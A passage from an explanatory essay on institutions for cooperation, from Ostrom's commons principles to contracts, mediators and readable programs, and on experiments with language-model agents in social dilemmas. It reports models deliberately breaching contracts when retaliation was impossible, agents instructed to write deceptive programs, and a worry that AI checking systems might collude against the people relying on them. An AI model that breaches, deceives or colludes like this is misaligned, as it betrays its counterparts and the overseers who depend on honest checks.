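Well-aimed punishment can also cost a group more than it gains. In the version of the game where each token spent on punishment takes 3 from the person punished, cancelling a free rider's gain costs the punishers 4 tokens and the free rider 12, so the group loses 16. If the free rider then gives 20 tokens every round, the group gains 12 a round and recovers the loss in the second round. Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton (2008) found that groups with punishment earned more than groups without it when the game lasted 50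 rounds, but not when it lasted 10.

Guala (2010) accepts that costly punishment, in which punishers give up something of their own, raises cooperation in the laboratory, but finds little sign that communities elsewhere rely on it. Guala argues that the institutions people develop for themselves usually require little sacrifice from punishers and give members a continuing relationship. The best evidence for this comes from communities that manage a shared resource.

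### Rules that users made themselves

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom described irrigation systems where farmers take turns using the water and monitor each other with almost no extra effort. The farmer whose turn is ending would like to keep the water a little longer, and the next would like to start early. Both are at the gate when the turn changes, so each prevents the other from cheating without making a special trip.

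Ostrom compared systems that had lasted a long time with others that had failed. The specific rules varied too much to explain the difference, so she looked for more general features that the lasting systems shared. The updated design principles are roughly as follows.

| Principle | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | People know who may use the resource and where it ends |
| Suitable rules | Rules fit local conditions, and costs are in proportion to benefits |
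| Collective choice | Most users can take part in changing the rules |
| Monitoring | The monitors are users or answer to them |
| Graduated sanctions | First offences bring small penalties, and repeated ones bring larger penalties |
| Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply |
| Right to organise | The government accepts the users' right to make rules |
| Nested layers | Larger systems have several levels of organisation |

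Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed about a hundred studies that tested the principles. According to Ostrom, two thirds found that lasting systems mostly followed the principles and that failed ones did not. Jacopo Baggio and colleagues (2016) compared 69 cases and found that the importance of each principle depends partly on the resource. Monitoring mattered more for forests and irrigation water than for fish that move around, where clear rules about who may fish mattered more. Such comparisons can't prove that the principles cause success, because communities that already get on well may find it easier to adopt them.

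States often did not create the institutions in these cases. Of 44 groups of coastal fishers in one comparison that Ostrom describes, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how, 11 had no organisation, and the government managed none. In Nepal, farmer-run irrigation systems generally performed better than government-run ones, even after researchers allowed for differences in the environment. States still mattered, if only because they could have overruled the users.

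None of the groups in these comparisons punished cheating with permanent defection, as Grim does. If everyone overfished forever because one person had cheated, they would ruin the resource for themselves too. A small fine for a first offence does less damage, especially if the offence was a mistake.

Rules imposed from outside can work worse than no rules. In an experiment in Colombia that Ostrom recounts, villagers decided how much time to spend harvesting from an imaginary forest. The experimenters let some villages discuss the problem and set a limit for others, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection in each round. At those odds, a penalty would have to be more than 16 times the gain to deter a selfish person. Villagers under the limit harvested more than those who could only talk.

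Frontier AI developers can't monitor each other as easily as farmers can at a shared irrigation gate, which is one argument for putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. Graduated sanctions also depend on a first offence doing limited harm, which might not be true of a secret attempt to win the AI race.

### Do language models join the group that punishes?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repeated Gürerk and colleagues' experiment with language models. Seven agents based on the same model played 15 rounds with the original 20-token budgets, rewards and punishments. The agents couldn't talk to each other, and their instructions gave the rules but no goal. Some of the models tested were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In the table, free riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

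| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Choices of sanctioning group | Free riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
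| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

The four ordinary models tended to increase their contributions over the rounds. Contributions from o1-mini fell to zero, while o3-mini at low and medium effort kept contributing roughly 10 tokens whatever happened. The other two reasoning models swung between contributing and defecting.

The agents' written explanations suggest a reason for the difference. Agents in groups that became more cooperative often justified their choices by the benefit to everyone. Agents based on o1-mini were more likely to mention free riding or Nash equilibrium, and one explained that without sanctions, contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. This is correct for a selfish player, because each token returns at most 0.8 to its contributor, in a group of two, and only about 0.23 if all seven agents join.

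However, the results don't show that more reasoning always means less cooperation. Average contributions from o3-mini rose with its reasoning effort, and at medium effort it never free-rode. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run. In the high-effort run, the agents earned an average of 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

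People in Gürerk and colleagues' experiment punished more often than they rewarded, but every model in the table did the opposite. A reward only moves a token from one member to another, while a punishment destroys 4 tokens in total. But if members reward each other regardless of what they contribute, a free rider loses nothing by free riding. Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that the models understood deterrence.

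All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and later evidence is mixed. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites further research in which reasoning models free-rode more. Teo's own experiment tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models. Their contributions stayed level or rose over ten rounds, whereas people's usually fall, and the option to punish did not increase them. The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but they didn't defect in the last round even when the instructions had announced it. Teo suggests that they recognised the type of game and responded with a fixed habit instead of working out what to do in each round. A fine large enough to deter an agent that calculates its payoffs may have little effect on one that acts from habit.

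Earlier models also struggled to share a resource. In GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, agents fish in a common lake for up to 12 months and can talk between catches. The lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and the remaining stock doubles each month up to that limit. Five agents can therefore each take 10 tonnes a month from a full lake without depleting it. If each takes 15, the remaining 25 tonnes grow to only 50, and the same fishing would empty the lake the next month.

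Even the best model kept the resource going in fewer than 54% of runs, a ceiling that *AgentCity* (2026) attributes to models of GPT-4's generation. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that most failures came from an inability to reason about the long-term effects of fishing. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that larger commercial models did better. Studies in 2026 have mostly changed the game instead of repeating it with the newest models. Some added elected leaders, for example, and *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) added relationships between the agents. The 54% figure is therefore a poor guide to what current models would do.

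GovSim's agents often failed because they didn't foresee the consequences of their choices, whereas o1-mini free-rode in the public goods game apparently because it had worked out its own payoff. Better reasoning might prevent failures like GovSim's without any institution, since an agent that foresees the collapse of the lake's fish stock has a selfish reason to prevent it. But the same agent would also see that it could catch more fish if only the others held back.

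## Commitments, contracts and mediators

An agent that wants the others to catch less fish has a reason to accept a limit on its own catch if the limit binds everyone. Punishment acts only after someone has cheated, and whoever punishes has to give something up to do it. Players can instead change the game before they play it, by signing a contract, handing their decisions to a third party, or showing each other the programs that will decide for them. Any of these can make cooperation rational for selfish strangers who will never meet again.

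### A contract that compensates the victim

Suppose the two developers in the running example sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator *t*. If both defect, neither pays.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | *t*, 3 − *t* |
| **A defects** | 3 − *t*, *t* | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − *t* by defecting. If B defects, A gets *t* by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is therefore the dominant strategy when *t* exceeds 1. A fine above 1 would deter defection just as well, but paying the money to the victim also gives the victim a selfish reason to report the defection.

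Both developers would sign, because they would otherwise both defect and get 1 each instead of 2. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) use this example with every payoff lowered by 3, then extend the idea to longer games. They prove that the players will reach the highest possible total payoff if one of them proposes a contract, any of the others can veto it, and the contract can depend on everything the players do.

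But the proposer can keep the whole gain. In the running example, A could demand that B pay 1 for the right to sign. B would end up with 1, the same as without a contract, and A would end up with 3.

### Handing the decision to a mediator

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) describe a mediator as a reliable entity that plays on behalf of those who ask it to, following a plan fixed in advance. The mediator can't force anyone to use it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which all players know the plan before they decide whether to delegate.

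Take a mediator that cooperates for both developers if both delegate, but defects on behalf of a developer that delegates alone.

| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating gives A the same payoff as defecting if B cooperates or defects, and 1 more if B also delegates. It gives A more than cooperating does, whatever B chooses. A can therefore delegate without knowing what B intends. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because A gets the same from delegating as from defecting if B is certain to defect.

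A developer that has delegated no longer chooses its own move, so nobody has to detect cheating or collect payments. But A has a reason to bribe the mediator. If the mediator secretly defected for A while cooperating for B, A would get 3 instead of 2 and B would get nothing. If B thinks this will happen with probability *c*, delegating alongside A is worth 2(1 − *c*) to B, compared with 1 for defecting, so B should delegate only if *c* is below one half.

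### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a computer program instead of a move, and the programs can read each other's text. Both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1 instead of 2, so neither gains by switching. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) traces the idea to a 1988 article by Howard.

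Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for such programs. In a single encounter, they can sustain much the same range of payoffs, including unfair ones, as patient players can through repeated play.

The identical-text rule is fragile because one extra space in A's program would make both programs defect, even if they were otherwise the same. In later designs, programs respond to what the other program does instead of how it is written. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study programs that run each other, so that each treats opponents that act alike in the same way.

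If two programs each decide by running the other, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on without end. To prevent this, each program can cooperate unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulate how the other program would play against it and copy the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates unconditionally, and all the others copy it. Against one of these programs, a program that always defects gets 1 + 2ε on average, which is only 1.1 when ε is 5%.

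*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) analyses programs that rely on proof. One of them cooperates if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects, so a defector can never exploit it.

Two copies of this program each find a proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperate, if the maximum proof length is large enough. This is surprising because each would seem to have to prove first that the other cooperates. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% expected the search to fail. It succeeds because of a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Roughly, if a system can prove that a short proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement itself. Here a short proof of cooperation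 would make the programs cooperate, because each cooperates when it finds one.

The same theorem makes a friendlier-looking program fail. This program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect, but two copies of it find a proof that they will both defect, and so they do. Critch and colleagues suggest that organisations about to open up their inner workings should first adopt the more suspicious rule of defecting until they have proof of cooperation.

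These programs all see their opponent's code in full. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models programs that have only partial information, such as which family of AI models the opponent belongs to. In its prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation possible in equilibrium and the amount that emerged when successful programs spread.

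### What the devices take for granted

A contract needs someone to establish who defected and to collect *t*, and the defector must be able to pay. The developers could deposit the money beforehand, but they would then have to trust whoever held it. A mediator has to be honest. Readable programs require proof that the code shown is the code that will run. Tennenholtz provides this by having one shared computer both compare the programs and run them.

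*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that "institutions" sometimes refers to arrangements that change the payoffs of a one-shot game or make conditional promises binding. By that definition, commitments, contracts and mediators are all institutions or depend on one. They replace a long relationship or a reputation, but they still need something the players can't tamper with.

AI may make commitments, contracts and mediators easier to set up. The owner of a software agent can publish its code, but people have no equivalent way to reveal their intentions. A program can detect a breach and trigger a payment automatically, and a mediator could itself be a program that both sides have inspected. Agents could also negotiate thousands of small contracts that would not be worth a lawyer's time. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026)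 recounts that economists have speculated about a "Coasean Singularity", in which agents drastically cut the cost of making deals.

Critch and colleagues think the idea could extend to human organisations. Two companies could let each other's representatives examine their policies, culture and staff, then sign a statement that each will cooperate once it is convinced that the other will. The statement would have no legal force, but if both companies really worked that way, it would be self-fulfilling, like the proof the two programs find.

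An LLM agent's behaviour, however, depends mostly on billions of numerical weights, and nobody knows how to prove from them what it will do. Its owner could also publish one model and run another. Special hardware might certify which model is running, but then everyone would have to trust the hardware's maker. Publishing the weights would also give competitors the developer's most valuable asset.

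The obstacles are even greater in a race between frontier developers. Executives decide whether to release a model, and they can't submit their decision-making as code. Rivals in different countries may have no court to enforce a contract between them. If winning is worth more to a developer than everything it owns, no penalty it could pay would deter it from defecting.

### Why bargaining can fail even when promises bind

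The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will reach the best joint outcome, whoever has the rights to begin with. Suppose an early release would earn developer A 4 but cost developer B 6. If A has the right to release, B can pay A 5 to wait, and both are better off by 1 than if A had released. If B has the right to forbid the release, A would offer at most 4 for permission, which is less than B's loss of 6, so A waits in this case too.

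If the harm instead falls on 60 people who lose 0.1 each, and reaching an agreement with each of them costs 0.05, bargaining costs 3 in total, more than the 2 that waiting would gain. AI agents that cut the cost to 0.01 per person would make the deal worthwhile again. But each of the 60 would still prefer that the others pay A, and people who don't yet know they will suffer harm can't bargain at all.

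Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie (2005) found a problem that remains even when contracts cost nothing to make and all players have full information. In their model, each player can make binding promises of payment before the game and uses them strategically.

The trouble appears in the running example if a lone defector gets 3.5 instead of 3. Suppose each developer promises to pay the other 1.6 for cooperating. If these promises stand, cooperating is dominant, the payments cancel out and each gets 2. But A can do better by promising B 5 if A itself cooperates, which in effect commits A to defect, and 1.1 if B cooperates. B then gets 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so B cooperates, and A gets 3.5 − 1.1 = 2.4. Since B could do the same, mutual cooperation isn't stable. With the original payoff of 3, these promises would earn A only 1.9, less than the 2 it gets from mutual cooperation.

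It therefore matters who may propose a contract. Christoffersen and colleagues' guarantee holds when a single agent proposes it, but they show that the guarantee can fail when two or more agents may do so.

Private information causes a different failure, which Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite analysed in 1983. Suppose a pause by B would be worth between 0 and 100 to A and would cost B between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely. Each knows only its own figure, so B can gain by exaggerating the cost and A by understating the benefit. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary arrangement without an outside subsidy can bring about every worthwhile deal here. The best possible arrangement produces a pause only when the benefit exceeds the cost by at least 25. That covers 56% of the cases where a pause would be worthwhile but 84% of the potential gain, because the missed deals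 are the less valuable ones.

Better negotiators may come closer to that limit, though they can't get past it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining under private information, reports that more capable models realise more of the available gains and more reliably avoid contracts that leave them worse off. Verifiable disclosure could also help by removing some of the private information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends readable programs to this case by letting them disclose information conditionally as well as cooperate conditionally.

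### Commitments that do harm

A player that can make commitments can also use them to threaten others. Critch and colleagues add a third move, encroachment, to the prisoner's dilemma, which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. If a player encroaches on a cooperator, the encroacher gets 4 and the cooperator gets −2. If a player encroaches on a defector, the encroacher gets 2 and the defector gets −1. If both players encroach, each gets 0.

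If only A can commit, it could show B a program that defects if B defects and cooperates one time in ten if B cooperates. B gets 0.2 on average by cooperating and at most 0 by defecting, so it cooperates, and A averages 2.9. A fairer commitment would have given each of them 2.

If both parties can commit, each has a reason to commit first, and incompatible demands could leave both with a payoff of 0. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* describes two countries that leave a dispute to their representatives. War remains possible because even brilliant strategists may fail to settle on the same equilibrium. Binding instructions to the representatives help only if the countries find instructions that suit them both.

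Commitments can also hurt outsiders. A shop's promise to match any competitor's price can keep prices high for customers, because a competitor that cuts its price wins few customers from that shop. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites research in which such clauses make the monopoly price the dominant strategy for every seller. Duclaux and colleagues have a similar worry about AI systems that developers use to check each other. If transparency helps those systems cooperate, it may also help them collude against the people who rely on the checks, so a developer may want to limit what the systems can learn about each other.

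### Contracts between AI agents

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts on agents that learn by trial and error. In a prisoner's dilemma with 2, 4 or 8 players, agents that could sign contracts reached the best joint outcome. Agents that trained separately did not, and neither did agents that could reward each other but could not promise the rewards in advance.

Another test closely resembled Coase's argument. An ambulance approaches a merge behind slower cars. Each step of delay takes 100 from the ambulance's reward and 1 from each car's, so the ambulance gains by giving the cars some of its reward to let it through. Agents with contracts did much better in this test than agents without them. In harder games, such as one where agents had to keep a river clean so that apples would grow, ordinary training often failed to find good contracts. Training worked better when the agents first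 practised under randomly chosen contracts. In all the tests, the software applied contracts directly to the agents' rewards, so the agents could not break them.

Wyse and colleagues let language models write their own contracts. Two agents crossed a small board where each square required a red or a blue chip, and each agent had chips of only one colour. They could promise to use their own chips for each other's later moves, but didn't have to keep the promise. Without contracts, the six models tested broke 32% of these promises on average, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

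On boards where neither agent could finish alone, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract. With contracts that software translated into code and carried out automatically, the rate rose to 79%. With contracts in ordinary language, which an AI judge interpreted move by move, it fell to 46%. The terms were about as generous in both cases, but the agents with ordinary-language contracts made fewer additional trades, apparently because they thought the contract already covered what they needed. All six models are now old, so the size of these effects may not carry over to current ones.

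Newer models don't necessarily keep their word when nobody enforces it. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol carry out catering contracts over 11 weeks. Each model's partner was a program that kept its side of the contract until it saw a breach. Depending on the model and its role, the models breached first in 16% to 90% of games. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer. It typically withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived, when its partner could no longer retaliate.

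Most of the customers' breaches seem to have been deliberate, judging by the agents' written reasoning. Breaches were no rarer when the contract was easier to fulfil. The agents were instructed to maximise their own payoff. Telling them not to breach first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, cut the breach rate to between 3% and 13% but also reduced their earnings.

A contract can also be only partly binding. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a seller that can spend 8 to adapt a product for one buyer, raising its value to that buyer from 10 to 22. Once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer almost nothing, and the seller does best to accept. A seller that foresees this won't adapt the product, so a net gain of 4 is lost.

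An option to buy at 15 can solve the problem. The buyer will use it only if the seller has adapted the product, so adapting earns the seller 15 − 8 = 7. But if the buyer may ignore the option and make a new offer, the seller is in theory no better off than without a contract. Yao and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and compared them with people in an earlier laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz. The table shows how often the seller adapted the product.

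| | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 41.5% | 0% |
| Option, but the buyer may make a new offer | 67.2% | 0% |
| Option, with no new offer allowed | 90.9% | 100% |

The weaker contract helped people, perhaps because it gave them a shared idea of a fair price. It did not help the agents, which behaved as the theory predicts even when Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to maximise profit. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough. Still, if other agents behave like this, contracts between them may need to be tighter than contracts between people, who often honour agreements they could get out of.

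### Agents that play by submitting code

Language models could make readable programs more practical, because they can judge what code will do without a formal proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters. Suppose A cooperates if it judges that B's program will cooperate, and its judgement is right with probability *r*. B then gets 2*r* on average by cooperating and 3 − 2*r* by defecting, so cooperating is at least as good for B if *r* is at least 3/4.

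Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this kind of judgement on 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' descriptive names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. That would be accurate enough for the running example, and o4-mini is an old model.

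But those 239 programs weren't written to fool a language model, so Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each agent wrote ten versions of its program and could read the opponent's previous version before writing each new one. Some agents were instructed to deceive where it would help. Their programs included feints and attempts at exploitation, but they didn't score much better than their opponents. The same model wrote the programs on both sides, so the result is little evidence of how a weaker agent would do when it has to read code from a stronger one.

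## The same AI agents under different mechanisms

Experiments on repetition, reputation, punishment and contracts mostly use different games, models and instructions, so it is hard to tell which of these four best supports cooperation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde et al., International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) keeps the games and models the same and changes only the mechanism. A mechanism here is an arrangement that can make cooperation serve the agents' goals without changing those goals.

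### Six agents and four games

The six agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played in every combination, including against copies of themselves, and made more than 50,000 decisions. They were told to maximise their own points. The moves had neutral labels to discourage the agents from recognising a famous game and giving the textbook answer.

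| Game | How to cooperate | Each gets if all cooperate | Each gets if all defect | Best payoff for a lone defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Public goods, three players | Put 1 point into a pool that grows by half | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Traveller's dilemma | Name the highest price | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Trust game | Invest, or share the returns | 10 | 4 | 20 |

The prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the running example. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. A seller therefore earns more by undercutting the other by 1 than by matching any price above 2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to put more money into a partner's business, and the partner decides whether to share the returns. A selfish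 partner won't share, so an investor who foresees this won't invest.

Under repetition, agents kept the same partners, saw the last three rounds, and had an 80% chance of playing another round after each one. Under reputation, they changed partners every round and saw the new partner's recent history. One version showed only the partner's own games, and a fuller version also showed what the partner's earlier partners had done before, and so on.

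With contracts and mediators, the agents had to write the rules themselves. Each agent proposed a contract or mediator, then all voted for as many proposals as they liked, and the proposal with the most votes won. A contract attached a payment to each move and took effect only if every agent signed. A mediator's plan specified what the mediator would do for each possible number of agents that delegated to it. A careless plan could cooperate even when only one agent delegated, leaving that agent open to exploitation.

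### What the theory promises

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four kinds of mechanism can turn an outcome into an equilibrium if every player prefers it to some equilibrium of the original game. For repetition and reputation, the result also assumes that the game is likely enough to continue. The proof relies on threats like Grim's, where the punishment is a return to the original equilibrium.

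The guarantee is weaker for reputation when agents see only a partner's own moves. Players still can't gain by cheating first, but they may not want to carry out the threats that deter cheating, because other agents can't tell punishing from cheating by looking at those moves alone. The three-round histories in the experiment also have only this weaker guarantee. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so the theorem doesn't predict that agents will cooperate.

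### What the agents did

In the table, a score of 0 is the average payoff if everyone defects, and 1 is the average payoff if everyone cooperates. The right-hand column shows the score after a simulation in which agents that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | Equal shares of each agent | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | – |
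| Reputation, fuller record | 0.227 | – |
| Mediator | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contract | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o cooperated much. The newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. With mechanisms in place, the agents mostly justified their choices by their own payoff, so they seem to have cooperated because doing so increased that payoff.

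These averages combine games with very different results. The scores below are the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report for each game, converted to the same scale.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
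| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the score is the fraction of moves that were cooperative. In the trust game, it measures only how often the investor invested, because once the investor does, the two players get 20 between them whether or not the partner shares. Contracts clearly led only in the public goods game. Repetition did best in the trust game and came close to contracts in the prisoner's dilemma, without any outside party to enforce cooperation.

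Contracts can also divide the gains unevenly, which an average across models doesn't show. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 on this scale, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45.

### When high earners spread

The selection process simulates users switching to whichever agent earns more. A simplified population in the running example shows why this selection reduces cooperation without a mechanism but increases it with one. Let *p* be the share of agents willing to cooperate; the rest always defect.

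| Mechanism | A willing cooperator gets | A defector gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2*p* | 1 + 2*p* |
| Mediator that cooperates only if both delegate | 1 + *p* | 1 |
| Repetition, with Grim and δ = 0.8 | 4 + 6*p* | 5 + 2*p* |

Without a mechanism, defectors always earn 1 more than cooperators, so they take over. With the mediator, agents that delegate earn more even when they are rare. With repetition, Grim earns more only if *p* is above one quarter. The rise to 0.992 under repetition may therefore have depended on starting with enough agents that return cooperation, and a population with fewer of them could have moved toward defection.

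The process also chose only among the six existing agents, so it couldn't produce a new one designed to exploit the survivors, as a determined developer might. Tewolde and colleagues could not run the process for the reputation mechanism, because agents that keep changing partners don't have a separate payoff against each opponent.

### Why reputation did badly

Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the mechanisms differ in how easily an agent can see what they change and use that to decide well. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator reduces the choice to whether to delegate, but an agent has to interpret a history of past games. In 58% of decisions in the reputation games, agents were uncertain about what the other players intended or would do, judging by the agents' written reasoning. Agents also cooperated less when given the fuller record than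 when given the simpler one.

Further tests in the prisoner's dilemma give this explanation some support. With the fuller record, cutting the history from three rounds to two raised the score from 0.36 to 0.54, although extending it to four also raised it slightly, to 0.41. Lowering the chance of another round from 80% to 70% raised the score to 0.47. In theory, this change should lower the score, because a good reputation is less valuable when fewer rounds are expected.

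Some agents also had trouble using mediators. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, which is mainly why contracts scored higher at first. Selection then made these weaker agents less common, and the gap closed.

But reputation may also have done badly because of how this version worked. The agents received raw histories and no shared rule for judging them. They defected against recent defectors at least 80% of the time, but they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, so a good record did little to help an agent. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, agents that could describe each other's conduct in words cooperated far more, though each group there ran on a single model.

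Agents also couldn't refuse a partner. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) cites an experiment in which language models' cooperation in public goods games rose from 19% to 85% when they had both reputations and the option to cut ties with defectors.

The ranking changed completely in a stag hunt that Tewolde and colleagues ran as a check. Agents averaged 3.67 out of 5 points without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediators, 4.79 with repetition, and about 4.9 or more with either form of reputation. In a stag hunt, agents need only assurance that the others will cooperate, and a record of past hunts provides it. With contracts, agents also have to work out payments, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to reach the better equilibrium. The best mechanism therefore depends on whether the agents need enforcement or only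 assurance.

### Selfishness depends on the prompt

An earlier study, *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), found much more cooperation without any mechanism. It paired models that each had 100 points and could either keep them or give them to the other player, who would receive double. The payoffs are those of the running example multiplied by 100. The table shows how often the models gave in 100 trials.

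| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 95 | 16 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 3 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 100 | 96 |

In a public goods game, asking GPT-4o to work through the decision in several steps cut its contributions from 96% to about a third. When groups of four played for ten rounds, the reasoning model o1 earned more than GPT-4o within mixed groups, but groups with more o1 members earned less. If one player took points from another, o1 paid to punish the taker 59% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-4o. In the DeepSeek and Claude families, though, the reasoning versions punished less in some games and more in others.

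Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning reduces cooperation, but *CoopEval*'s newer models defected with or without reasoning. The instructions may explain much of the difference, because *CoopEval* told its agents to maximise their own points, while Li and Shirado's prompts set no goal and described the cooperative move as giving.

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in games rewritten as stories about AI risks. In one, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Each of 15 models played against itself. In the prisoner's dilemma stories, both sides cooperated 47% of the time on average, ranging from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. The rate was 59% for GPT-5.2 and 75% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both of which had almost always defected in *CoopEval*. Given only the payoffs, the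 models chose the equilibrium move 91% of the time.

So a language model doesn't have one fixed level of selfishness that a mechanism must overcome. An operator can make its own agent more cooperative by changing the agent's instructions, but it can't count on other operators to do the same, which is why it makes sense to use mechanisms that also work on selfish agents.

### Describing a mechanism in the prompt

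Cobben and colleagues also tested five interventions on six models. They described each intervention in the prompt and left the story otherwise unchanged. Without any intervention, the models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 62% of the time. A trusted mediator raised this by 31 percentage points and contracts raised it by only 3. The effects of messages, penalties and side payments fell between these two.

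This mediator only recommended a move to each side, whereas *CoopEval*'s mediators moved on the agents' behalf. In a prisoner's dilemma, a recommendation gives a selfish player no reason to cooperate, since defecting still has a higher payoff. Tewolde and colleagues exclude recommendations from their mechanisms for this reason. The 31-point gain therefore probably shows that the models tend to follow advice from a trusted source, and an agent with stricter instructions to maximise its own payoff might ignore that advice.

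Promises that help in a stag hunt can make matters worse in the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other. A driver who is sure that the other will swerve does best to go straight, but if neither swerves, they crash. When Cobben and colleagues told the models that the other side would swerve, crashes rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages.

### A market with cheats

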